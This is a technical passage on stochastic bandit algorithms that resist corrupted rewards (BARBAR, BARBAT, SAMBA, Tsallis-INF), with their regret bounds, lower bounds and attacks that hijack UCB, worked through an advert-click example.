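Δ ≤ 4√(2 log T / n) + 4C/n.

At least one of the two terms on the right must then be Δ/2 or more, so n is at most the larger of 128 log T / Δ² and 8C/Δ. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the corruption adds at most 8C to the regret from that arm, whatever its gap. Lykouris and colleagues state their theorem with the weaker term C/Δ for each arm but remark that C alone is enough. The total regret is then of order KC plus the sum of log T / Δ over the worse arms. Wang and colleagues prove this bound even for attacks after the draw.

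With an attack budget of C = 1,000, the platform shows the worse advert at most about 41,400 times and loses at most about 8,300 clicks. Without the defence, it would lose almost 200,000 clicks to an attack with a tenth of that budget or a little more.

When nobody attacks, the wider intervals typically separate after about 16,800 showings of each advert, and the learner loses about 3,400 clicks. The ordinary intervals take about 2,760 showings and lose 550 clicks. The learner also has to guess C in advance. If the guess is too low, the attacker can still get the best arm dropped, and if it is too high, the learner keeps showing bad adverts longer than necessary.

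### Running many eliminations at once

To avoid extra regret when there is no attack, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination with separate data. In each round, the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. The attacker has to alter rewards before this random choice, so on average at most 1 unit of its budget C reaches the slow copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units reach it, or about 7.6 units for δ = 0.01. The slow copy therefore only needs to widen its intervals by order log T / n, instead of C/n. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

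The fast copy finds the best arm with about the usual regret if nobody attacks. An attack may make it settle on a bad arm, and the learner then has to wait for the slow copy to drop that arm.

This still requires knowing C, so the full algorithm, which Lykouris and colleagues call a multi-layer race, covers all budgets at once. It runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), with the small leftover probability going to layer 1. If a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If the algorithm picks a layer with no arms left, it plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

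With a million rounds there are about 20 layers. The table shows how an attack with C = 100 spreads over some of them.

| Layer | Rounds it gets, about | Corruption that reaches it, on average at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 6 |
| 7 | 7,800 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 980 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 |

From layer log₂ C onwards, hardly any corruption gets through. The proof uses the first such layer, which needs order log T / Δ² pulls of a bad arm to drop it. The algorithm picks that layer about once in C rounds, and the layer divides its pulls among up to K arms, so the wait can last of order KC log T / Δ² rounds. The faster layers may play the bad arm all that time, at a cost of Δ per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

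(KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) × (the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms).

Corruption multiplies the ordinary regret from learning instead of adding to it. Even with C = 0, the regret grows with the square of log T, because the algorithm must identify the bad arms separately in each of the log T layers.

In the advert example this guarantee is almost useless. A layer whose radius is √(2 log T / n) + 2 log T / n typically needs about 6,600 rounds to tell the adverts apart. For C = 100 the proof relies on layer 7, which gets that many rounds only after about 840,000 page views. By then the platform may have lost about 170,000 clicks. A real attack may do much less harm, since faster layers can recover from some corruption, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

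Lykouris and colleagues also show that, in each arm's share of the bound, C can be replaced by the larger of the total change to that arm and the total change to the best arm. This doesn't lower the bound when an attacker only erases clicks on the best advert, because those changes count in every other advert's share.

### BARBAR: pull bad arms less, but never drop them

Gupta and colleagues made the cost of corruption additive. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), gives every arm a chance to recover and forgets old data. It works in epochs, which are blocks of rounds that grow roughly fourfold:

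1. Set every arm's estimated gap to 1.
2. Plan λ / (estimated gap)² pulls of each arm for the next epoch, where λ is a number of order log(K log T / δ). The epoch lasts as many rounds as the planned pulls add up to.
3. In each round of the epoch, draw an arm at random, with probability proportional to its planned pulls.
4. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's total reward by its planned pulls to get its average. Subtract a sixteenth of the arm's old estimated gap from each average, and take the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best mean.
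5. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the cautious estimate minus the arm's average, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger, where m is the number of the epoch. Go back to step 2.

The random draws in step 3 limit how far the attacker can move an arm's average. Suppose an epoch has N rounds, the attacker makes changes totalling c in it, and the learner pulls an arm with probability q. The arm gets about qN pulls, and about qc of the corruption lands on them, so its average moves by about c/N. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit of 2c/N, apart from ordinary noise. In plain elimination, the attacker can aim all of its changes at an arm's n pulls and move the average by c/n, where n may be much smaller than N.

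A shift of about c/N can hide only gaps of that size or smaller. An arm whose gap it hides gets at most λ4^m pulls in the next epoch, which is at most 4N because N ≥ λ4^(m−1). Each of those pulls adds regret Δ, and Δ is at most of order c/N, so the attack adds regret of order c for that arm. Some of the error carries over into later epochs through the cautious estimate in step 4, but its effect on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch, while the cap on pulls grows by only a factor of four. The total added regret therefore remains of order c.

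Summed over epochs and arms, the attack costs at most of order KC. With probability at least 1 − δ, BARBAR's regret is at most of order

KC + (the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms) × log T × log((K/δ) log T).

To bound the expected regret, the learner sets δ = 1/T, which makes the second term log²(KT) times the sum of 1/Δ. In the hardest clean problems, where every gap is about √(K/T), an attack of up to order √(T/K) does not change the order of the regret, ignoring logarithms. For two arms and a million rounds, √(T/K) is about 700. The race's bound, by contrast, already gets worse when C is a constant.

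BARBAR's constants are large, though. In the published algorithm, λ is 1,024 × ln(8K log₂ T / δ), or about 20,000 for the two adverts with δ = 1/T. The first three epochs then last about 842,000 rounds and show both adverts equally often. Even without an attack, the platform would show the worse advert about 470,000 times over the million page views and lose about 94,000 clicks, only slightly fewer than if it chose between the adverts by coin flip. Anyone using BARBAR at this scale would have to choose a much smaller λ, which the theorem doesn't cover.

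BARBAR's regret can actually grow in proportion to KC, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the factor K from its bound. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. The attacker waits for a late epoch and sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout it, so C equals the length of that epoch. All arms now look equally good, and BARBAR schedules the maximum number of pulls for every arm in the next epoch. Each bad arm then gets at least C pulls, for a regret of at least about (K − 1)C. With 100 arms and 1,000 altered rounds, the regret would be at least about 99,000.

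Gupta and colleagues can remove the factor K if the learner has extra information. If it knows C, it can dilute the corruption by adding pulls of the arm currently ahead to each epoch. Knowing the smallest gap or the best arm's mean is also enough. If the attack can only occur at the start, the learner can restart plain elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, because every run that begins after the attack has clean data. The paper left open whether the factor K can be removed in general to reach order C.

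### BARBAT: epochs the attacker cannot stretch

In the example that breaks BARBAR, the attack makes the next epoch K times as long. Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (NeurIPS 2025) prevents this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. In its algorithm, BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), epoch m lasts about Kλ4^(m−1) rounds regardless of the rewards. Most arms get λ / (estimated gap)² pulls as before, and the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets the remaining rounds.

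The longer epochs dilute the corruption K times as much. An attack of size c moves an average by about c/N, and the epoch length N is now about Kλ4^(m−1), so each bad arm adds regret of order c/K in the next epoch. Over K arms, the added regret is of order c.

Giving one arm so many pulls is risky because it may be the wrong arm. If an arm with gap Δ leads because of the attack, the attacker must have spent order ΔN on it. The learner then loses order ΔN in the next epoch, so this also adds regret of only order c. An arm can also lead by bad luck. BARBAR uses one failure probability for the whole game, but BARBAT lowers it in each epoch as the epochs get longer, which keeps the expected loss from bad luck small. This also means the learner doesn't need to know T.

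The preprint, Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, states the bound in full. The expected regret is at most of order

C + (the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms) × log T × log(KT) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ in the last term is the smallest gap. That term is the price of the fixed epochs, and it doesn't grow with T. The published version gives the bound in shorter form as C plus the sum of log² T / Δ. This is one factor of log T above the lower bound.

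Hu and Chen tested the framework with ten cooperating learners who share what they find, over 50,000 rounds with 12 or 16 arms and C of 2,000 or 5,000. BARBAT had lower regret than the three algorithms it was compared with, and its regret rose least when C increased. Two of those algorithms, BARBAR and a regularised-leader method, ran separately for each learner without sharing, so part of BARBAT's advantage over them comes from cooperation. The third did share, so that comparison is better evidence for BARBAT itself.

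BARBAT may not have been the first algorithm to remove the factor K from the corruption term. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, list two variants of BARBAR that already had a corruption term of order C. One of them, CBARBAR, was designed for problems where the learner picks several arms at once. Its bound in their table is the same as the short form of BARBAT's bound.

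### SAMBA: one probability per arm

Liu and colleagues take a different approach. They analyse SAMBA, an algorithm that Walton and Denisov had proposed for bandits without an attacker. SAMBA keeps no averages, epochs or confidence intervals. It stores one probability per arm, starting at 1/K, and updates the probabilities after each round:

1. Call the arm with the highest probability the leader.
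2. Draw an arm according to the probabilities and see its reward R.
3. If the learner drew the leader, lower every other arm's probability p by α p² R / (the leader's probability), where α is a fixed step size.
4. If the learner drew another arm, multiply its probability by 1 + αR.
5. Give the leader whatever probability remains.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the platform shows the worse advert with probability 0.9. In about 6 rounds out of 100, the platform shows the better advert and gets a click, which raises that advert's probability from 0.1 to 0.11. In about 36 rounds out of 100, it gets a click on the worse advert, and the better advert's probability falls to about 0.0989. On average, the better advert's probability rises by 0.0002 per round, so it eventually takes the lead.

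An attack can reverse this, but only gradually. The fall in step 3 is proportional to p², so 1/p rises by only about α each time the leader gets a click. If the attacker makes the worse advert always get a click and the better one never get one for the first 1,000 rounds, 1/p grows from 2 to about 100. After the attack, 1/p shrinks on average by about 0.0145 per round, so the better advert needs about 7,000 rounds to recover. The platform loses about 1,600 clicks, including those lost during the attack. Arm elimination would have permanently dropped the better advert after 222 rounds of the same attack.

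Liu and colleagues make this argument general. While the best arm isn't leading, 1/p shrinks by at least some fixed amount ξ per round on average, and a corruption of size c adds at most about 2αc. For small α, ξ is roughly αΔ, so each unit of corruption takes of order 1/Δ rounds to undo. The regret is at most of order

K log T / Δ + C/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The conference version states the same bound. The first term has one log T, like UCB's, where BARBAR and BARBAT have two.

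Liu and colleagues call the algorithm asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. Their corruption term is larger than BARBAT's by a factor of 1/Δ, which is 5 in the advert example and 100 for a gap of 0.01. They also assume a single best arm, and the step size α must be below Δ/(r − Δ), where r is the best arm's mean. For the two adverts this limit is 0.5. A learner that doesn't know the gaps has to guess a safe α. A guess that is too low slows learning, since the bound for clean data is K log T / (αΔ) plus a constant.

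(Their attacker shifts the mean of each reward, and C adds up the shifts. An attacker that alters the drawn rewards can be simulated by one that shifts means at the same cost or less, so the guarantee covers the original model too.)

The table compares the guarantees for ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, over a million rounds with C = 1,000. It omits constants, so the figures show only how the terms scale.

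| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Learning term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with widened intervals | C and T | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Multi-layer race | T | 17,200 | more than the maximum possible loss |
| BARBAR | T | 17,200 | 10,000 |
| BARBAT | nothing | 17,200 | 1,000 |
| SAMBA | a lower limit on the gap | 1,400 | 10,000 |

The maximum possible loss here is 100,000, from playing a bad arm in every round. BARBAT has the smallest corruption term, but at this C its extra factor of log T adds more to the total than SAMBA's extra factor of 1/Δ. By these figures, SAMBA has the lower total until C is about 1,750, and BARBAT after that. The missing constants could move this crossover far in either direction. Regularised-leader methods reach order C + K log T / Δ, without either extra factor, but most of them solve a small optimization problem in every round.

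### No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C

Lykouris and colleagues give a short proof that clean regret must grow in proportion to C. In their example, one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess which is better, so in one of the two possible cases it loses at least C/2 on average. This holds even if the learner knows C and the attacker's strategy.

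A smaller gap doesn't help the learner. In the advert example, the attacker can lower the better advert's click probability from 0.6 to 0.4 by using an average of 0.2 of its budget per round, so a budget of 1,000 hides the difference for about 5,000 rounds. If the learner guesses, it loses an average of 0.1 clicks per round, or 500 in total. In general, the budget lasts for C/Δ rounds and the learner loses Δ/2 in each, so the loss is again C/2, provided the game is that long.

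Gupta and colleagues get a bound of the same order by using their coin-flip swaps only in the first 2C rounds. They also show that the loss is still of order C if regret counts only the rounds the attacker left alone. EXP3 keeps its observed regret near √T in this example only because its gains on the swapped rounds offset its losses on the untouched ones.

For realised regret counted in the altered rewards, EXP3's guarantee rules out a lower bound of order C that holds for every algorithm, because C can be much larger than √T. Lykouris and colleagues instead prove a lower bound of order C for algorithms that do very well on clean data, adapting an argument that Auer and Chiang used for fully adversarial rewards. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most order log T / Δ on every clean two-armed problem.

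- Run it on clean data where arm 1 pays with probability 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 with probability 1/2. It can pull arm 1 only of order log T / Δ² times in the whole game.
- Cut a long stretch of the game into intervals, each from some round C to round 3C. There are of order log T of them, so in at least one the algorithm pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average, of order 1/Δ².
- Now let arm 1's true click probability be 1/2 + Δ, so that it is the better arm. The attacker lowers it to 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds of that interval's starting point and then stops. This costs about 2ΔC, which is less than C.
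- Up to round C the algorithm sees exactly the data of the clean problem. Between rounds C and 3C it hardly pulls arm 1, so with constant probability it doesn't notice that the arm has improved.

Arm 1 looks bad in the altered rewards up to round C, so the learner gains at most about 1.1ΔC over always playing arm 1. In the next 2C rounds it loses about 1.9ΔC by playing arm 2, which leaves a net regret of about 0.8ΔC, of order C for a fixed gap. In clean regret the early rounds are also a loss, and the total is about 3ΔC.

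The theorem guarantees that some C between two chosen powers of T is damaging, but not that every C in that range is. For a million rounds, the range from T^0.3 to T^0.6 is 63 to about 4,000. The theorem also requires regret close to log T on clean data. Lykouris and colleagues extend it, in a slightly weaker form, to algorithms whose clean regret grows more slowly than log² T. Gupta and colleagues point out that an algorithm that accepts a higher power of log T might still avoid this damage.

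The result also concerns the loss on actual runs. For observed pseudo-regret, which averages over runs, regularised-leader methods achieve a dependence on √C.

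## One algorithm for stochastic, corrupted and adversarial rewards

The guarantees for the elimination methods, BARBAT and SAMBA hold only if each arm has a fixed reward distribution underneath the attack. EXP3 handles any rewards, but its regret bound still grows like √T on easy random rewards. A platform that doesn't know whether click rates are steady would like one algorithm that handles both cases. An algorithm has a best-of-both-worlds guarantee if its regret is of order log T / Δ, summed over the worse arms, when the rewards are random, and of order √(KT) when an opponent picks them.

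Bubeck and Slivkins gave the first algorithm of this kind in 2012. It starts by assuming the rewards are stochastic, keeps testing that assumption, and switches permanently to a method for adversarial rewards if the assumption fails. Auer and Chiang refined it in 2016. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) note in *Tsallis-INF* that the adversarial bound still has an extra factor of log T and that the learner still has to know T.

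Seldin and Slivkins introduced EXP3++ in 2014. It adds random pulls to EXP3 and uses them to estimate the gaps. Its regret on random rewards grew with the cube of log T, and a later version reduced this to the square of log T.

### How Tsallis-INF works

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, needs no switch, no extra pulls and no knowledge of T. It is a follow-the-regularised-leader method. Following the leader would mean always playing the arm with the lowest estimated total loss, which an opponent could predict. The regularised version instead chooses the probabilities p that minimise

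(the sum of p × estimated total loss) − (4/η) × (the sum of √p).

The first part favours the arm with the lowest estimated loss so far. The second part favours spreading the probability, since the sum of √p is 1 when one arm has all the probability and √K when all K arms share it equally. Apart from constants, this sum is the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. EXP3 solves the same problem with Shannon entropy instead. The learning rate η is 2/√t in round t, so the weight on the second part grows like √t. The estimated losses grow like t, so the first part gradually dominates.

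The minimisation has a simple solution, and the algorithm becomes:

1. Set every arm's estimated total loss to 0.
2. In round t, find the number x, below all the estimates, for which t / (estimate − x)² adds up to 1 over the arms.
3. Draw an arm with these probabilities.
4. Divide the arm's loss by its probability, add the result to its estimate, and go back to step 2.

A standard numerical method finds x in a few steps. If one arm is clearly ahead, x lies about √t below that arm's estimate.

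In the advert example, the two estimates differ by about 0.2t, ignoring noise. After 10,000 rounds the difference is 2,000 and x is about 100 below the leader's estimate, so the platform shows the worse advert with probability 10,000 / 2,100², or 0.0023. After a million rounds the probability is 0.000025. EXP3, with its learning rate set for a million rounds, would show the worse advert with probability 0.16 after 10,000 rounds.

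These probabilities are close to 1/(Δ²t), so over all rounds they add up to log T / Δ² pulls, the same order as UCB. This is about the right amount of exploration, because more pulls would add regret and fewer would leave too high a risk of settling on the wrong arm. Zimmert and Seldin show that the power 1/2 produces the factor 1/Δ² for every arm automatically. With any other power, the learner would have to tune the regulariser for each arm using its unknown gap.

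### The self-bounding argument

It is hard to prove that the algorithm behaves this way, because the estimates are so noisy. When the learner draws an arm with probability 1/(Δ²t), a single loss adds Δ²t to the arm's estimate. Over t rounds the noise grows to order Δt, as large as the difference the learner is trying to detect. EXP3++ made extra pulls to reduce this noise. Zimmert and Seldin avoid the problem because neither their algorithm nor their proof estimates the gaps. The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the regret.

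The upper bound holds for any rewards and has two parts.

- **Reacting to noise.** If the learner draws an arm that has probability p, its estimate can jump by 1/p. This costs at most about (η/2) × p^1.5 × (1/p)². It happens with probability p, so the average cost is (η/2)√p, or √(p/t). For EXP3 the corresponding average is η/2 per arm, no matter how rarely the learner draws the arm.
- **Reacting too slowly.** The regulariser holds the learner back from the leader, which costs about another √(p/t) per arm and round.

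Regret is therefore at most about 2√(p/t), summed over arms and rounds. The sum of √p over the arms is at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t over the rounds is at most 2√T, so the total is at most about 4√(KT). This is the adversarial guarantee, which is about 5,660 clicks for the two adverts.

Random rewards allow a much smaller bound, but only if the sum leaves out the best arm, whose probability stays close to 1. Zimmert and Seldin show that the best arm's share of the noise term is at most about 1/√t times the total probability of the other arms, so it can be absorbed into their terms. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) reaches the same kind of sum with a simpler proof.

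With two adverts, let P be the expected number of showings of the worse one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(p/t) over all rounds is at most about √(P log T). Leaving out small terms, the two bounds are:

- regret ≤ 2√(P log T), from the analysis above;
- regret = ΔP, because each showing of the worse advert costs Δ on average.

The second grows faster with P than the first, so both can hold only while P is at most 4 log T / Δ². Regret is then at most 4 log T / Δ, or 276 clicks. To have regret of order √T, the algorithm would have to show the worse advert a constant share of the time, and on random rewards that would give regret far above √T. This proof technique is called self-bounding because it bounds the regret in terms of itself.

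With every small term included, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem gives an upper bound on regret of 406 clicks for the adverts, compared with 553 for UCB. They also analyse a version that makes its estimates less noisy by measuring losses from a baseline of 1/2. When the arms' means are close to 1/2, its regret for large T is within a factor of two of the Lai-Robbins lower bound.

### What an attack adds

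Suppose now that an attacker with budget C alters the rewards before the learner draws its arm. The upper bound still holds for observed regret, since it holds for any rewards. The lower bound weakens, because altering the rewards can change the learner's loss relative to the best arm by at most 2C:

observed regret ≥ ΔP − 2C.

It follows that P is at most (observed regret + 2C) / Δ. Putting this into the upper bound and squaring both sides gives

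(observed regret)² ≤ (4 log T / Δ) × (observed regret + 2C),

and therefore

observed regret ≤ 4 log T / Δ + √(8C log T / Δ).

With more than two arms, 1/Δ becomes the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms. The learner runs the same algorithm and needs no estimate of C. With C = 1,000 in the advert example, √(C log T / Δ) is about 263.

The constants raise that figure considerably. The table gives the upper bounds from Zimmert and Seldin's theorem with all constants included, next to the EXP3 guarantee of 1,665.

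| Attack budget C | EXP3: observed regret | Tsallis-INF: observed regret | Tsallis-INF: clean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,665 | 406 | 406 |
| 100 | 1,665 | 606 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 1,665 | 1,720 | 3,720 |
| 10,000 | 1,665 | 5,290 | 25,300 |

With two arms and a million rounds, EXP3 has a better guarantee than Tsallis-INF once C reaches about 1,000, provided the learner knows T and tunes EXP3 for it. Tsallis-INF compares better in longer games. Over a billion rounds with C = 1,000, its upper bound on observed regret is about 2,050, compared with 52,700 for EXP3. Elimination with widened intervals has an upper bound of about 8,300 on clean regret for a million rounds and C = 1,000, but the learner must know C.

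The proof uses random rewards only through the inequality observed regret ≥ ΔP − constant, so it covers any problem in which that inequality holds. In one such problem, the gaps are fixed but the arms' means rise and fall together, as click rates might between weekdays and holidays. Zimmert and Seldin simulated this by switching the arms' mean losses between two levels, in phases that each lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before. The regret of Tsallis-INF stayed logarithmic, but UCB and Thompson sampling (which plays each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best) had almost linear regret. These two algorithms compare averages, and an arm's average depends on which phases the learner pulled it in. With steady means, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of all the algorithms they tested, and the less noisy version of Tsallis-INF was close behind.

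The guarantee becomes weak when the attack grows in proportion to T. If the attacker alters 5% of a million page views, C is 50,000, and the upper bound on clean regret exceeds the 100,000 clicks that choosing by coin toss would lose. Seldin and Slivkins proved that EXP3++ does much better if the attacker has to spread its changes out. In their model, the attacker can change at most tΔ/4 observations of any arm by round t, which is 5% for a gap of 0.2. These changes can at most halve the gap, and the regret of EXP3++ grows only as a power of log T. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for Tsallis-INF and left it as an open problem.

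### Why √C doesn't contradict the order-C lower bounds

The previous section showed that every algorithm has a clean regret of order C in the worst case. The bound for Tsallis-INF can contain only √C because it applies to observed regret. When a budget of 1,000 makes the two adverts look alike for 5,000 rounds, the learner's clean regret over those rounds is about 500 clicks, but its observed regret is zero on average.

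Clean regret exceeds observed regret by at most 2C, so Tsallis-INF also has a clean regret of order C + log T / Δ. With C = 1,000, the attack adds about 263 to the bound on observed regret and about 1,000 to the bound on clean regret, ignoring constants. Ito points out that the square-root bound is stronger, because it implies the order-C bound on clean regret, while a clean regret of order C implies only an observed regret of order C.

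Tsallis-INF had therefore already removed BARBAR's factor K from the corruption term. Hu and Chen list the clean regret of Tsallis-INF as C plus the sum of log T / Δ, which is a factor of log T better than BARBAT. They defend BARBAT on practical grounds, since regularised-leader methods such as Tsallis-INF must recompute their probabilities after every reward. This makes them hard to use when the learner must commit to many pulls at once or share the work among several machines.

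Lykouris and colleagues proved an order-C lower bound on observed regret for algorithms with very low regret on clean data, including Tsallis-INF. The bound concerns the loss on individual runs, so pseudo-regret, which averages over runs, can be smaller. On runs where the learner notices too late that the attacker has stopped lowering the better arm's rewards, it loses an amount of order C. On other runs it switches early and earns more than the arm it is compared with, because it played the other arm while that arm gave higher rewards. These losses and gains largely cancel in the average.

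The √C bound cannot be strengthened to hold on nearly every run. Zimmert and Seldin cite Auer and Chiang's proof that an algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret on random rewards cannot also have the optimal high-probability bound on adversarial ones. The best-of-both-worlds guarantee is therefore less useful than the formula suggests to a platform that plays only one game and cares about the worst plausible outcome.

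### When the square root is the best possible

Ito proved a nearly matching lower bound for observed pseudo-regret, which is measured on the altered rewards. The attacker shrinks the gap to √(ΔK/C) for the first C/Δ rounds, using at most C total corruption. If it hid the gap completely, the learner would have no regret on the altered rewards in those rounds. Telling the arms apart at the reduced gap takes about C/Δ rounds, so the learner finds the best arm only when the attack is over. By then its regret is of order √(CK/Δ).

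For four adverts, one with click probability 0.6 and three with 0.4, a budget of 1,000 is enough to shrink the gap from 0.2 to about 0.028 for 5,000 rounds. The resulting regret is of order 141 clicks, ignoring constants. The learner would detect a larger remaining gap more easily, and would lose fewer clicks per mistake if the gap were smaller.

Ito proved that with four or more arms and Δ below 1/4, every algorithm has regret of at least order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), or √(KT) if that is smaller. The upper bound has log T next to K in both terms, which raises the square-root term by a factor of 3.7 for a million rounds. Masoudian and Seldin narrowed this gap in 2021 by replacing log T under the root with the logarithm of about (K − 1)T / (C Σ 1/Δ). For the two adverts and C = 1,000, this is log 200, or 5.3, which reduces the square-root term from 263 to 163. Ito conjectures that Zimmert and Seldin's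 bound is optimal up to a constant for algorithms that do reasonably well on every random problem.

In the expert problem, the learner sees every option's loss in every round. Ito showed that in this setting EXP3's exponential weights, with a learning rate that decreases as 1/√t, give regret of order log K / Δ + √(C log K / Δ), and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

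All these results require the attacker to act before the learner draws an arm. If the attacker sees the arm first, the altered loss depends on the learner's draw, and Ito notes that the identities used in the proof no longer hold.

### More than one best arm

The self-bounding proof assumes a single best arm. It can leave one arm out of the upper bound, but every other arm needs a positive gap so that the lower bound can offset its term. If two adverts tie for best, the second has a gap of zero, so its √(p/t) terms add to the upper bound but showing it adds nothing to the lower bound.

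Zimmert and Seldin suspected that only their proof needed the assumption of a unique best arm. In their experiments with one bad arm and several identical good ones, the regret of Tsallis-INF fell as they added good arms. Ito confirmed this in a separate 2021 paper by proving a logarithmic bound for the unmodified algorithm with ties. Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended the result to other regularisers by giving each arm its own learning rate. Of the regularisers they studied, the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2 gave the best bounds for the standard bandit problem.

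Under attack, ties do change the observed-regret bound. Jin and colleagues report that Ito's version has an extra term that is zero on clean data but can be as large as C. If an attacker makes one of two equally good adverts look better for a while, a learner that splits its showings between them earns less than the better-looking advert would have in the altered rewards. The extra term doesn't affect the order of the clean regret, which already contains C.

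Later work analyses individual rounds as well as the total. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, proved that the probability of playing any given bad arm in round t falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, even with several best arms. With a single best arm, they also proved that it cannot fall at a faster rate. But the constant contains K⁴ and 1/Δ⁸. For the two adverts it is about 23 million times an unspecified factor, so the result describes the long-run rate and gives little guarantee over a million page views.

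Hu and Chen point out that regularised-leader methods still need this assumption in problems other than the standard bandit, such as when the learner picks several arms at once, whereas BARBAT's extensions to those problems don't.

### Variants that exploit small losses or avoid the optimisation

Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret …*, reduced the adversarial bound for problems in which some arm rarely fails. The new bound is of order √(KL) + K, where L is the best arm's total loss, and the learner doesn't need to know L or T. If the better of two arms fails in 1% of a million rounds, √(KL) is about 141, compared with 1,414 for √(KT). The gain is small for adverts because most people who see one don't click on it, so L is close to T.

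Tsallis-INF cannot guarantee this because the noise term in its regret bound is too large. If only one arm fails in a round and the learner picks that arm with probability p, its expected loss is p but the noise term is proportional to √p, much larger when p is small. Zhang's algorithm therefore shifts probability away from unlikely arms, sometimes down to zero, before it draws an arm. It also bases its learning rate on its losses so far instead of the number of rounds. Its regret on random rewards is still of order log T / Δ, summed over the worse arms, but the proof again assumes a single best arm.

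Another line of work replaces the regulariser with random noise. In each round the learner adds a fresh random number to every arm's estimate and plays the arm with the best result, so it has no equation to solve. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Fréchet-type Tail Distributions* (2024) proves best-of-both-worlds guarantees for heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally takes very large values, again by self-bounding. Lee and Ito (2025), in *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, looked for the noise that would reproduce Tsallis-INF. For two arms, their numerical results suggest a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution, and they proved a best-of-both-worlds guarantee for such noise. With more arms, they found a case that violates the condition the standard proof relies on, so it is still open whether symmetric noise works there.

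## A total attack budget, spent after the arm is seen

BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF all rely on the attacker committing to its changes before the learner draws an arm. Many attackers can wait until afterwards. A bot, for example, can see which advert a page shows before deciding whether to click. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes another case. Large platforms often choose the arm, collect the reward and update the algorithm in separate modules, so someone who tampers with the data passing between modules can see both the arm and its reward.

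In this model, each round has four steps:

1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The arm's fixed distribution produces a reward.
3. The attacker, who sees the arm and the reward, may replace the reward with another number.
4. The learner sees only the replacement.

The budget C caps the total size of the attacker's changes to the rewards. When the rewards are clicks, it caps the number of clicks the attacker erases or fakes. Changes to the rewards of arms the learner didn't pull don't count, because nobody sees those rewards.

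Any attack that fits the corruption model uses no more of the budget here. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the change to the pulled arm's reward is never more than the largest change to any arm's reward. So every lower bound for corruption also holds for attacks made after the arm is seen.

### What the attacker gains by waiting

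An attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls can spend its budget only when the learner pulls the arm the attacker wants to hide, so choosing arms at random no longer protects the learner. Suppose BARBAR draws an arm with probability 0.01 in each round of a 10,000-round epoch, so the arm gets about 100 pulls. An attacker who must act before the draw and spends 50 units of its budget on that arm moves the arm's average by only about 0.005. An attacker who waits can spend all 50 units on the 100 or so pulls and move the average by about 0.5. The slow layers of the multi-layer race also lose their protection, because an attacker who erases every click on the better advert corrupts the data in every layer.

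### Hijacking a good algorithm

Jun and colleagues worked out how small a budget such an attack needs. Their attacker wants the learner to pull one target arm almost all the time. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged, but when the learner pulls a better arm, it lowers the reward by slightly more than that arm's lead over the target. As in Ma and Zhou's attack on EXP3, the target then looks like the best arm, and a good algorithm pulls the others only on the order of log T times. The attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount on each of those pulls, so the total change is of order log T. Raising the target's rewards instead would take a far larger budget, because the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round.

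In the advert example, the attacker can erase every click on the better advert. Its average under UCB is then 0, so UCB shows it only while the confidence radius √(2 log T / n) is above 0.4, the worse advert's click rate. This happens about 173 times in a million page views. About 104 of those visitors would have clicked, so the platform loses almost 200,000 clicks because the attacker erased about 104.

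The attacker doesn't need to know the arms' means. In Jun and colleagues' attack, the attacker keeps its own averages of the true rewards and lowers the observed average of every other arm to a safe distance below the target's. They prove that the total change to the rewards is of order log T against UCB and against epsilon-greedy, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the best average and sometimes pulls one at random.

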